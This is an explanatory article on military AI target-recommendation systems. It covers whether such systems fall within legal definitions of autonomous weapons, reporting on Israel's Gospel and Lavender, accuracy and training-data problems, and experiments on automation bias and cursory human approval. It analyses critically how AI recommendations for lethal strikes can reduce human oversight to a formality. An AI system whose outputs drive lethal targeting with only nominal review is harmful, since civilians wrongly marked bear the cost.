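# AI target-recommendation systems and the definition of autonomous weapons

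## Why a target-recommendation system is not an autonomous weapon by definition

Armed forces use software that sorts through surveillance data and recommends people, buildings or objects to attack. Lawyers and diplomats class these target-recommendation systems as decision-support systems, which filter information, make predictions or recommend actions but leave the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon also carries out the attack. Once activated, it identifies, selects and engages (uses force against) targets without human intervention. Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that operators launch into an area they have defined. The Harpy compares the radar emissions it detects with a library of known hostile signatures and attacks any match without further human confirmation.

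States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts landmines and booby-traps. A Group of Governmental Experts, open to every member state, drafts the text by consensus. Its documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapon system", or LAWS.

Armies usually select targets in several steps. NATO doctrine, as Sari summarises it, sets out a targeting cycle that runs from the commander's goals, through finding and identifying candidates, to the attack and an assessment of the result. In planned operations, staff put a candidate on a list, check the intelligence behind it, and then validate it by checking whether it is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement allow the strike. Commanders rank and approve the candidates that pass. Just before firing, the crew must still confirm that what they are about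 to attack is the approved target. Targets that turn up unexpectedly go through a shortened version of the same checks.

International humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict, attaches duties to these steps. Attackers may strike only military targets (distinction), may not cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain (proportionality), and must take feasible steps to verify targets and spare civilians (precautions). Verification concerns the particular object because, as Sari points out, someone can know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the shape on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. These duties bind the people who plan and decide on an attack whatever tools they use, so they still apply when the software falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon.

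### The argument and where it came from

Critics argue that decision-support systems are not autonomous weapons under the definitions diplomats use, because a human gives the order to attack. They also argue that an officer may approve machine-made recommendations with so little thought that human judgement is only nominal. If both claims hold, rules that cover only autonomous weapons miss a large part of the problem that made states want rules.

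Press reports in 2023 and 2024 on Israel's use of the Gospel and Lavender in Gaza made this argument widely known, but its parts are older. Merel Ekelhof, in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), argued that the debate on autonomous weapons focused too narrowly on the weapon, because humans exercise control throughout the targeting process. Klaudia Klonowska, in a yearbook article for 2020, argued that the legal review that states must give new weapons should also cover decision-support software. In the same year, Arthur Holland Michel wrote a study of military AI for the UN's disarmament research institute, which Sari cites on the risk that human involvement becomes nominal. Taylor Woodcock (2023) asked whether algorithmic advice displaces the human reasoning that the proportionality rule requires. Ruben Stewart and Georgia Hinds, writing for the International Committee of the Red Cross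 (ICRC) in October 2023, examined AI in military decision-making more generally, before The Guardian published its account of the Gospel on 1 December.

Nobody in this group set out the whole argument in the form above. The chronology still matters, because the claim about wording depends on the texts, not on what the Israeli systems did.

### Three definitions

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may find potential targets and cue them to the operator, as long as the operator still decides which ones to select. The directive applies to both categories,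 according to the annotated text from the think tank CNAS (2023). Software that compiles target lists but is not part of a weapon fits neither category.

The 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* (2025), the running draft used by the GGE on LAWS in Geneva, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of at least one weapon with other technology. Together, these parts must be able to identify a target, select it and engage it with no human operator intervening in those tasks. A system can still meet this definition if a human sets the parameters of the target, or if it could be used without killing anyone.

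The Group adopted its final wording on 4 September 2026, as paragraph 25 of its report. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, EJIL:Talk!, 2026) quotes the opening sentence, which now defines the weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", all "without intervention by a human being operating the system", and the engagement must be one "that results in loss of life".

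Shortly before delegates adopted the paragraph, the Chair told them that the words "is capable of" govern everything after them, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript produced by speech-recognition software. Neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function determines whether it meets the definition. The Group had considered proposals based on those criteria but had not adopted them.

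Under subparagraph A of the June 2026 draft, which Sari reproduces, a system stays inside the definition when humans have determined only "a set of potential targets" or their characteristics. It falls outside when the people who plan, order or conduct the attack have fixed the specific target or group for it to strike. Delegates then argued over what a "specific group" was. Norway's representative offered a vehicle with a particular licence plate as a specific target and a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road as a specific group (machine-made transcript of 1 September, United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). On her reading, three named combatants in different parts of the battlefield were neither. The Chair gave a looser account on 4 September, describing a specific group as one that the attacking personnel "have themselves determined",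 such as a particular formation. A category within which the system chooses its own targets does not qualify.

An earlier draft might have treated decision-support systems differently. The Group's text of 28 August 2024 covered systems that could carry out the three tasks "or support the accomplishment of these tasks". Software that proposes targets supports those tasks almost by definition. It is unclear how widely the clause would have applied, since the draft was still describing weapons. The drafters had removed the clause by 8 November.

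### A house, an officer and an aircraft

Suppose software lists a house as the home of an enemy commander, an officer approves the strike, and the crew of a separate aircraft bombs it. The claim that this software is not an autonomous weapon by definition has to be consistent with each clause of the definitions.

Sari finds that military manuals and scholarship understand a weapon as something designed or intended to kill, injure or damage. A weapon system also includes the components directly necessary for the weapon to work. A bomb can fall and explode without a target list, so the software that produces the list is not such a component. In EJIL:Talk!, Sari compares this software to a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, which can fire without it. The December phrase "functionally integrated" would exclude both the station and the software from the definition of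 a weapon system.

"Operating together" is less clear-cut. The Chair maintained that the new phrase meant the same as the old one. Sari doubts this, and he seems right, because sensors, analytical software and weapons can operate together in a network even if nobody built them as a single system. Under the final text, then, the software, the aircraft and the bomb might well form one combination, but they would still have to perform all three functions unaided to meet the definition.

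The software plausibly identifies targets, since "identify" in the Group's debates usually means matching a person or object against a stored target profile, and a system that links a house to a commander does something close to that. Whether it also selects them depends on what "select" means, which no authority has defined. Sari distinguishes a narrow sense from a broad one. In the narrow sense, to select is to commit to one target in preference to others, which the officer does in the example. The broad sense also includes the searching, identifying and sifting that come before, much of which the software has done. The ICRC used the broad sense in 2015. The British government made a finer distinction in 2018, when it argued that the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles automatically, detects targets using parameters its controller has set but cannot both detect and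 select them on its own reasoning. Sari prefers the broad sense, arguing that targeting is a long series of narrowing steps and that even an autonomous weapon performs only some of them.

The software does not engage. Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), who compared the two technologies in 2025, put the difference in these terms: an autonomous weapon executes a targeting decision, while a decision-support system informs one. The contrast also shows up in where each does its work. Sari's examples, set out along the targeting cycle, give roughly this picture:

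| Stage of the cycle | Decision-support system | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and identifying | Detects and classifies objects in video, satellite imagery and other intelligence | Searches an assigned area with its own sensors for matches to a profile |
| Checking and validating | Cross-references sources for analysts to weigh | Treats a match as validation and approval |
| Ranking | Reportedly helps staff to prioritise targets | May choose between several matches in its area |
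| Attacking | No role; people order the strike and another system delivers it | Uses force |

Decision-support systems are therefore used at more stages of the targeting cycle than autonomous weapons are. A headquarters has computing power, data and time that a munition in flight lacks, so an autonomous weapon tends to take over near the end, after humans or other systems have done most of the work of narrowing down the targets. The definition depends on the stage in the last row of the table, even though much of the work that determines who or what dies happens in the earlier stages.

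The combination cannot complete the sequence without human intervention, because the officer approves and the aircrew releases the bomb. The officer has also determined a specific target, so the exclusion in subparagraph A applies. The house example thus falls outside all three definitions on more than one ground, whichever sense of "select" is used. Sari notes that Mustafa Can Sati draws the line between the two technologies differently in a 2026 doctoral thesis. But the critics' claim about wording is sound for software that is separate from any weapon.

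### The same software connected to a weapon

In another version of this example, an armed drone replaces the aircraft. It receives the location of the house directly from the software and can launch its missile without anyone's order. The officer's approval screen remains, but a commander can turn it off.

With approval turned off, the drone and the software together identify, select and engage targets, so they are an autonomous weapon under any of the definitions. With approval turned on, they still appear to meet paragraph 25, because it is based on capability and they could strike without the officer's review. Subparagraph A, however, seems to exclude them whenever personnel determine the specific target. This is an inference from the wording and the Chair's explanation; the Group recorded no view on such a case. If this inference is right, whether the same equipment meets the definition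 depends on how a unit uses it on a given day.

The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, has had manual and automatic modes for decades. In both, its radar and computers detect, track and classify aircraft and missiles. In manual mode, the computer recommends an engagement and a crew member must order the launch. In automatic mode, the system launches at tracks that meet preset criteria unless the crew stops it. Under the US directive, manual operation fits the semi-autonomous category, while automatic operation fits the autonomous category, which includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

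To the person at the console, the Patriot's manual mode looks much like the officer's list, because a machine has found and sorted the targets and a human accepts or refuses them. The directive covers the Patriot in both modes because it has a launcher attached, but it does not cover the list. However, a Patriot crew may have only seconds to decide about an incoming missile, while an officer could take longer over a house because it does not move.

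Networks make the distinction even harder to draw. In EJIL:Talk!, Sari observes that the parts of a network that find, validate and fire on a target may change with circumstances, so it may not be possible to say in advance which combination is the weapon. Read literally, the capability test might cover components merely because they could feed into an autonomous weapon. On that reading, recommendation software now used with piloted aircraft could become part of a LAWS once an army connects it to a suitable drone, with no change to its code.

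### Whether a cursory approval counts as intervention

So far, we have assumed that the officer's approval is a real decision. Suppose instead that the officer spends a few seconds on each house and approves nearly all of them. None of the three definitions requires a minimum amount of time, information or thought for an intervention. On the natural reading, any human act is enough if the weapon would not fire without it.

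Some States in the Group wanted autonomy in fewer than all three functions to suffice. They objected that a weapon now escapes the definition if it fails to meet just one function, which could happen when a person merely rubber-stamps the targets a machine proposes. Sari calls this a valid concern. He would return to two functions, selecting and engaging, and define selection broadly, so that lawyers would ask which selection tasks humans had performed and which they had left to the system. This would improve the treatment of the armed drone, because a final click would count as only a small part of selection. It would not change the result for the house and the aircraft, because the software in those cases still does not engage anything.

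The Chair referred to targets that personnel "have themselves determined". An officer who approves a machine's list in bulk has arguably determined very little, so the exclusion in subparagraph A might not apply. Norway's reading also suggests this, because houses scattered across a city are not one specific group with a common identity in space and time. Both points are inferences, and other delegations would probably resist them. In the United Nations transcript of 1 September, Israel's representative argued that the essential question is who determines the target, and that once personnel have done so, the critical judgement "has already been made by the human". She did not address in that statement how much thought the determination requires.

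An officer's approval of a target may become unsound over time, even if it was careful when given. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) for 31 August, Ireland's representative called the exclusion a loophole because an operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer a system operates in space and time. She was speaking of weapons, but the same problem affects a list of houses because their occupants move.

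These readings matter because the definition determines where the other provisions apply. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes paragraph 25 as the foundation for all the provisions that follow it. In the draft of December 2025, those provisions include "context-appropriate human judgement and control", training for operators, and measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own assessment. Each is written for LAWS, so together they would protect the judgement of an officer supervising the armed drone, if the drone qualifies, but not that of an officer who works through the same list and sends an aircraft.

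## What was reported about the Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy?

Israeli intelligence personnel have described working much like the invented officer who approves houses from a machine-made list. Most of what the public knows comes from two investigations by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. The first, *‘A mass assassination factory’* (+972 Magazine, 2023), appeared on 30 November 2023, less than two months after the Hamas-led attack on Israel that began the war in Gaza. It drew on seven unnamed current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. The second, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), relied on six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to generate targets. Fortune (2024) noted that +972 shared these accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's article does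 not independently confirm them.

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommended buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender marked people as suspected militants, and Where's Daddy? alerted the military when a marked person entered the family home.

### From surveillance data to a strike

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) set up a Targets Administrative Division in 2019, with hundreds of officers and soldiers, to produce targets faster with AI. According to RUSI, a London defence think tank, the division combines drone footage, intercepted communications, open-source information and data on how individuals and groups move. The Gospel processes this material and recommends places to attack.

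Many of the Gospel's targets were homes. +972's sources described automatic recommendations to strike private houses because suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad lived there. A former intelligence officer said someone looked at each recommendation before the attack but did not need to spend long on it. Another source, who had worked in the division, recalled following a checklist and being judged on the number of targets produced.

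Five of the sources said that each target file also gave the number of civilians likely to die. Commanders could set a general limit on this number. One source said that under "Collateral Damage 5", staff could strike any target whose file listed five or fewer likely civilian deaths.

Abraham's sources described Lavender as software that learned the characteristics of known militants from surveillance data and then searched the rest of Gaza's population for people who shared them. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's score, as could frequently changing phones or addresses. The army chose the score above which someone became a potential target. In earlier wars, "human target" had referred to senior operatives, whom officers investigated one by one. Lavender made it practical to mark the most junior operatives as well.

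An officer then checked the marked person, often only to confirm that the target was a man. Officers entered names into Where's Daddy?, which tracked those people and sent an alert when they reached home. The sources told Abraham that striking people at home was easier than finding them on military duty. But the person could have left by the time the bomb fell. On several occasions, officers had not checked in real time and the target was absent.

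Before the strike, staff still had to estimate civilian deaths, choose a weapon and plan the attack. They estimated deaths with software that Abraham's sources considered inaccurate. The IDF first used "Fire Factory", a tool for rapidly planning airstrikes, in combat during the 2021 war in Gaza, according to IEMed (2025), the yearbook of a Mediterranean policy institute in Barcelona.

### How many targets, and how much of the increase was due to AI

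The best-known figure for speed comes from Aviv Kohavi, the IDF's chief of staff until January 2023. He told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the IDF had at times in the past created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the war of May 2021 the new division's "machine" generated 100 a day.

This comparison is between a slow period and eleven days of fighting, when the division had every reason to work as fast as it could, so it cannot show how much of the increase came from AI. The new targets may also have been less valuable. +972's sources recalled that after ten days of 100 to 200 strikes a day in 2021, the air force had no targets of military value left. Yet by Kohavi's count, the division had been adding 100 targets a day throughout.

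In October 2023, the army again had fewer approved targets than the government wanted to strike. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, repeats the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. When the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that 1,500 targets had been struck, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why not 5,000. Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November, after 35 days of war, the IDF said it had attacked 15,000 targets, compared with at most 6,231 in the 51-day war of 2014.

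Ben Daniel argues that AI closed the gap. It probably helped, since on 2 November the IDF credited the Gospel with producing targets "at a fast pace". But the 15,000 also included rocket launchers, tunnels, armed squads and high-rise buildings, and the IDF has never disclosed how many came from the Gospel. The targeting rules had also changed. A security official told +972 that in earlier operations the army did not regularly mark the homes of junior Hamas members. Once those homes became eligible, the target list would have grown even if analysts had compiled it by hand, though surely more slowly.

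### The 37,000 people and the 20 seconds

Abraham's sources said Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. Nobody has published how many of them the IDF attacked or killed. *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*, a sceptical Jerusalem Post article from September 2026, points out that Abraham's own report described a further step before a strike. One source told him that after Lavender had marked someone and an officer had checked the target, bombing was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage".

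The total also depended on where the army set the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. One officer told Abraham that the number changed constantly as a result, and that broader definitions included police officers and civil defence workers.

The "20 seconds" came from a single source, an officer estimating how long he normally spent on each target before authorising a bombing at one stage of the war. It is not a measured average, and other officers may have taken longer. It also leaves out any time other staff spent on civilian harm and planning. At 20 seconds each, one person could have checked all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts.

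### What "90% accuracy" could mean

About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They found Lavender 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas, and the army then gave officers sweeping approval to use the system's lists.

"Accuracy" can mean at least two things here. One is the share of all Gazans whom the system classifies correctly, as militants or as civilians. The other is precision, the share of marked people who really are militants. The two can differ greatly when militants are a small minority. Gaza had about 2.3 million inhabitants, and +972 gives Israel's estimate of Hamas's membership as roughly 30,000. A system that classified 90% of each group correctly would mark 27,000 members and about 227,000 other people, so nearly nine in ten of its marks would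 be wrong. The total, around 254,000, would also be far larger than the reported list of 37,000. The staff checked people already on the list, so the figure is almost certainly precision.

On that reading, if the rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no affiliation with Hamas. A sample of 300 would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, which would give a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people wrongly marked. No public data shows how many of them died.

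Neither the IDF nor Abraham's sources disclosed the exact size of the sample or the threshold in use when staff drew it. If the army later lowered the threshold, the error rate would probably have risen. It is also unclear how the checkers decided whether Lavender was right. If they used the same intercepts and phone records as Lavender, they could have repeated its mistakes. "Affiliation" may have covered people with no combat role. A check of names also cannot show how many militants the system missed, whether it had linked each person to the right house, or whether that person was at home when the bomb fell.

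### The missing examples of rejected targets

The Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), a Washington think tank, studied the 2021 war and found that the IDF had trained its target-generating AI on data that lacked examples of what analysts had examined and rejected as targets. The military had discarded that material, so the system had only examples of what analysts had accepted.

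The rejected cases matter because they are the difficult ones. Suppose a plumber visits the homes of several militants and phones them often. An analyst sees that he repairs pipes and drops the case. If that decision is kept on file, a model could learn from it that such visits and calls are weak evidence. Otherwise, the model learns only that militants visit and phone one another, and the plumber looks like one of them. Engineers also cannot test the model on old rejections to see how many it would wrongly mark if those records are missing.

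Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning, a way to train a model without confirmed negatives. Engineers give the model a set of known members and treat everybody else as unknown, and the model ranks the unknown people by how closely they resemble the members. The method can perform well, but it relies on assumptions about how the known members were chosen. If they were unusually easy to detect, or if the label was loosely defined, the scores will reflect that.

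JINSA's finding concerns the 2021 system, and the IDF may have kept records of its rejections since then. However, RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication that the military had a process for correcting Lavender while it was in use. Checks like the one Abraham's source described would have provided little data for correcting it, because rejecting a name only because it belongs to a woman doesn't help the model identify which men are civilians.

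### The IDF's reply

The IDF responded to the Lavender report in April 2024 and published a longer explanation of its data tools that June. It commented again in September and October 2026, after the release of *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor whose title is the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. The IDF's position has stayed much the same.

| Point | The intelligence sources | The IDF |
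|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A system that marks suspected militants as potential targets | A database for cross-referencing intelligence on militants |
| Checks on a marked person | The army did not require officers to examine the underlying data | Analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal and military definitions |
| Expected civilian deaths | Commanders set numbers that staff could apply to many strikes | Binding directives never gave automatic authorisation for a fixed number |
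| Who decides | Officers, often as a "rubber stamp" | Intelligence officers identify targets and operational commanders decide on strikes |

Part of this disagreement is about words. Both sides accept that a person approved every strike, which is why the systems fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) reproduces the IDF's statement to the Guardian that Lavender is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The officers could agree, since on their account a name still needed approval. Lavender could also be a database and still hold a score for each person in it.

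The IDF went further in a denial quoted by The Conversation, saying that it does not use any AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. This contradicts the officers' description of Lavender.

The two sides also contradict each other on verification, although less completely than it first appears. The IDF cites its binding directives, which are rules, while the officers were mostly describing practice, and soldiers under pressure may well skip a required check. But the officers also claim that the army itself approved the shortcut after the sample check, which is harder to reconcile with the IDF's account. Either that approval existed and effectively overrode the directive, or the officers misunderstood or misreported it. An order granting the approval would settle the matter, but neither side has published one.

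The IDF has also questioned the witnesses' credibility. In its statement of 11 September 2026, it argued that nobody could verify who they were or whether they had served. A military official then told i24NEWS (*IDF*, 2026) that targeting has seven stages and that the film's interviewees worked only in the first, with no access to the rest. The objection has some force against the "20 seconds" claim, because an officer who saw only the early stages might not know about later checks. It fits less well with the account in *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) of another witness, an officer who listened to families going about their lives and then gave the clearance to bomb them.

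Abraham and Szor interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, but the six officers may be among them, because Abraham and Szor had already published some of the testimony in +972 and the Guardian. According to i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026), the IDF complained that the film's accounts of strikes contain no dates, places or casualty figures that anyone could check. The same article reports that the IDF had no copy of the film and relied partly on a representative's notes from a public screening.

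### What outsiders have been able to confirm

The IDF discusses both the Gospel and Lavender by name, so their existence is not in dispute. In its October 2026 rebuttal, the IDF calls Lavender a database that "assists intelligence analysts" (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*). An intelligence official told the Washington Post, in an investigation carried by the NZ Herald, that the IDF requires an officer to sign off on any recommendation from its "big data processing" systems, which implies that the systems do make recommendations.

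Some independent evidence supports the claim that the IDF scores people. In April 2024, the Guardian reported on a talk given at Tel Aviv University before the war. In it, a colonel from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find further members of armed groups from a list of known ones. He was speaking of the earlier 2021 war and did not name Lavender, but his account is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial that it uses AI to identify operatives. Human Rights Watch had unusually direct evidence about a different tool, which monitors evacuations through mobile phone data, because the Israeli military had put personal data on Gaza residents online, apparently by mistake.

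The figures of 37,000, 90% and 20 seconds come only from the officers' accounts. Nobody outside the IDF has published the sample check, the model's scores or a record of how long reviewers took. The IDF could release at least summary figures without naming a source or revealing a method. Its decision not to is understandable in wartime, but it leaves the officers' figures as the only ones available.

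### Later use in Israel, Ukraine and the United States

Israel has continued to expand its data systems. During Israel's 2026 campaign against Iran, the commander of Matzpen, the IDF's software unit, told Ynet in *Seconds that save lives* that everyone from headquarters to the pilot now worked with the same system and data. Bob reports in *Inside the IDF unit that extended big data to the Iran war* that Matzpen works with the intelligence agencies Mossad and Shin Bet to adapt its applications for use in Gaza, Lebanon and Iran. Neither article establishes that the IDF used Lavender against Iran.

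Haaretz reported in 2026 on a newer system, Server in the Sky (SITS), which moves some of the analysis closer to the aircraft. Kikar HaShabbat's *המסמכים נחשפים* (5 June 2026) describes internal documents about SITS and a related system called WAPS. Together, the systems use AI to analyse intelligence in real time, manage fleets of drones over Gaza and Lebanon, and continuously add to a bank of targets. The IDF replied that the technology is an aid and does not replace human judgement. Kikar HaShabbat calls the systems autonomous, but none of these tasks involves firing a weapon. The systems do combine target recommendation and drone control in one network, which is much closer to the connected drone discussed earlier than a list on an officer's screen is.

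The United States uses the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, which combines satellite imagery and other intelligence to propose targets. NATO bought a version in 2025. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that Maven, running with Anthropic's Claude model, had suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, provided their coordinates and ranked them by priority. Ukraine's best-documented system, Avengers, has the narrower job of searching video from drones and cameras for Russian equipment. Ukraine's defence ministry says it detects about 12,000 pieces a week. An analyst can often check a detected tank by looking at the picture, but can't tell from a picture of a man entering his house whether he belongs to Hamas.

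## How a recommendation can displace the judgement of the person who approves it

An officer who has to approve a strike on a man in his own home needs more evidence than a picture. Critics of AI target-recommendation systems argue that if the officer relies on the software's answer alone, the approval is only nominal. They give five reasons why this might happen, some backed by much better evidence than others: the software filters what the officer sees, the officer cannot inspect how it reached its result, people tend to trust machines, recommendations arrive too quickly to check, and commanders reward approval.

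### What the officer cannot see

Target-recommendation software is useful partly because it leaves information out. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, note that designers intend these systems to give a simplified picture of the battlefield, and that the way a system ranks potential targets affects which ones its user notices. An officer with a list of houses does not see the houses that the software left out, and may not see evidence in a resident's favour. In the earlier example of the plumber who phones militants because he repairs their pipes, the file may contain the calls and visits but not the repairs, so an officer could read all of it and still approve the strike.

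Human analysts also leave things out, but an officer can ask an analyst why she suspects the plumber and whether she considered another explanation. A machine-learning model may combine many weak signals into one score, and even its engineers may be unable to explain why one man scored higher than his neighbour. The officer then has little basis for challenging the score, so he can either look for separate evidence, if he has time, or accept the score.

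### Whether people defer to machines

Automation bias is the mechanism critics cite most often, and researchers have tested it directly. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed people a rapid series of eight images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

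In the first experiment, the 135 participants changed their identification 58% of the time when the robot disagreed with them, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. In the second, the 423 participants did so 67% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. This happened although the robot had told participants in both experiments that it could make mistakes.

These are large effects, but the participants could not check the advice because the symbol had disappeared. Those in the second experiment also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Someone who half remembers a symbol and thinks a partner remembers it better has a fair reason to switch. Nobody received advice from a human, so the results cannot show how much of this deference was specific to machines.

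Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, compared how people respond to advice from an AI and from a human analyst. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then offered most of them advice from one of the two sources, which was right or wrong at random. Participants changed their answer in 23% of the trials with advice. If half of the advice was wrong, it would have contradicted about half of the first answers, so people probably gave way in a little under half of the disagreements. The predicted rate of switching to the AI's answer was 20% for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25% for those with a little, and fell to 16% for those with the most.

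Military training may help people reject wrong AI advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier images, which participants could check against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 trials and civilians in 143 of 1,592, but these totals include trials in which the AI was right. In trials where the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

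Even the adjusted rates somewhat understate how often wrong advice misled people, because it can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. If participants were as accurate as in their practice rounds (77% for cadets, 52% for civilians), wrong advice overturned roughly 11% of the cadets' correct answers and 35% of the civilians'. The gap between the groups is still large, but the surveys took place three years apart and cannot prove that training caused it.

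Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. This finding is less secure because, judging by the number of trials, they seem to have counted people who already had the right answer and so had no reason to switch.

Accidents have happened both when crews relied on automated systems that failed and when they rejected a correct identification. In 2003, two accidents involving American Patriot crews killed three people after the system's automated tracking and identification failed and the crews followed their practice of defaulting to its automatic settings. According to Kahn and colleagues, the computers on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

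Israeli personnel distrusted the machine in two experiments much closer to the disputed systems. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports that 2,015 of them used a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky (2026), who teaches the law of war at the University of Haifa, describes what appears to be the same research in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. He carried it out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many civilians were likely to die. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky found no automation bias and complains that legal scholars have repeated claims of such bias so often that they risk becoming conventional wisdom.

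He has a point, but officers can prefer human sources and still approve many bad recommendations from software. If officers approved 80% of the targets that analysts proposed and 70% of those that software proposed, they would show an aversion to software and might still let most of its mistakes through.

Advice from a human may displace a person's judgement as much as advice from a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then asked them to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imagined war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed again. The study had no group without advice, so some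 cadets might have changed their answers anyway.

None of these experiments matches what the Israeli officers described. Holbrook's participants and the West Point cadets answered before they saw any advice, whereas Lavender's reviewers started with a name the system had already marked. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of face matching, cites preliminary evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they decide for themselves first, so the experiments may understate the danger. But participants may also take less care than an officer would over a real strike, because their mistakes hurt nobody. Automation bias among trained officers is therefore a reasonable worry, but it has not been proven.

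### Twenty seconds for each name

Even an officer with no bias can do very little in 20 seconds. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. The participants then saw the answer of a simulated recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time. Seeing its answers improved their accuracy, especially when they had seen the faces only briefly. But they were still less accurate on average than the system alone, and their accuracy fell when it was wrong.

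That success rate is close to the 90% that Abraham's sources gave for Lavender, and their figures can be used to estimate what a short check could achieve. Suppose the 90% held for the whole list of 37,000 names, so that about 3,700 were wrong, and one officer spent 20 seconds on each of the 37,000, checking only that the target was a man. The work would take about 206 hours. If 95% of the wrongly marked people were men, the officer would remove about 185 names, and the share of wrong names on the list would fall from 10% to about 9.5%.

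At ten minutes a name, the same list would take nearly 6,200 hours to check, or almost eight weeks of full-time work for 20 officers. Suppose this longer check removed half of the wrongly marked people and, by mistake, one in twenty of the real members. The list would lose about 1,850 people with no link to Hamas and about 1,665 real members. A commander who counted only targets would see that weeks of work had left him with about 3,500 fewer.

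These figures are not an estimate of deaths, because the share of men and the results of the longer check are invented, a name on the list did not always lead to a strike, and the figures leave out relatives and neighbours.

The commander's reaction matters because, according to one of +972's sources, the division that produced targets judged its staff by how many they produced. An officer in that position who rejects a name has to justify the rejection and falls behind, and approving the name avoids both. Officers who approve names for this reason are doing the job as their commander has defined it, not showing automation bias. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with whoever wrote the procedures.

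Speed also causes harm that no reviewer can correct. Blanchard and Bruun point out that faster decisions allow more attacks before better information arrives, including information that civilians are present.

### When decision support becomes a de facto autonomous weapon

Blanchard and Bruun warn that, at worst, armed forces may use a decision-support system as a de facto autonomous weapon, meaning that the person in charge exercises only nominal oversight and passively approves whatever the system recommends. They give the Gospel as an example of a system that could be used this way, because the army reportedly organised its work to move quickly from recommendation to attack. The term "de facto autonomous weapon" describes how a unit operates and does not bring the software within the diplomatic definitions.

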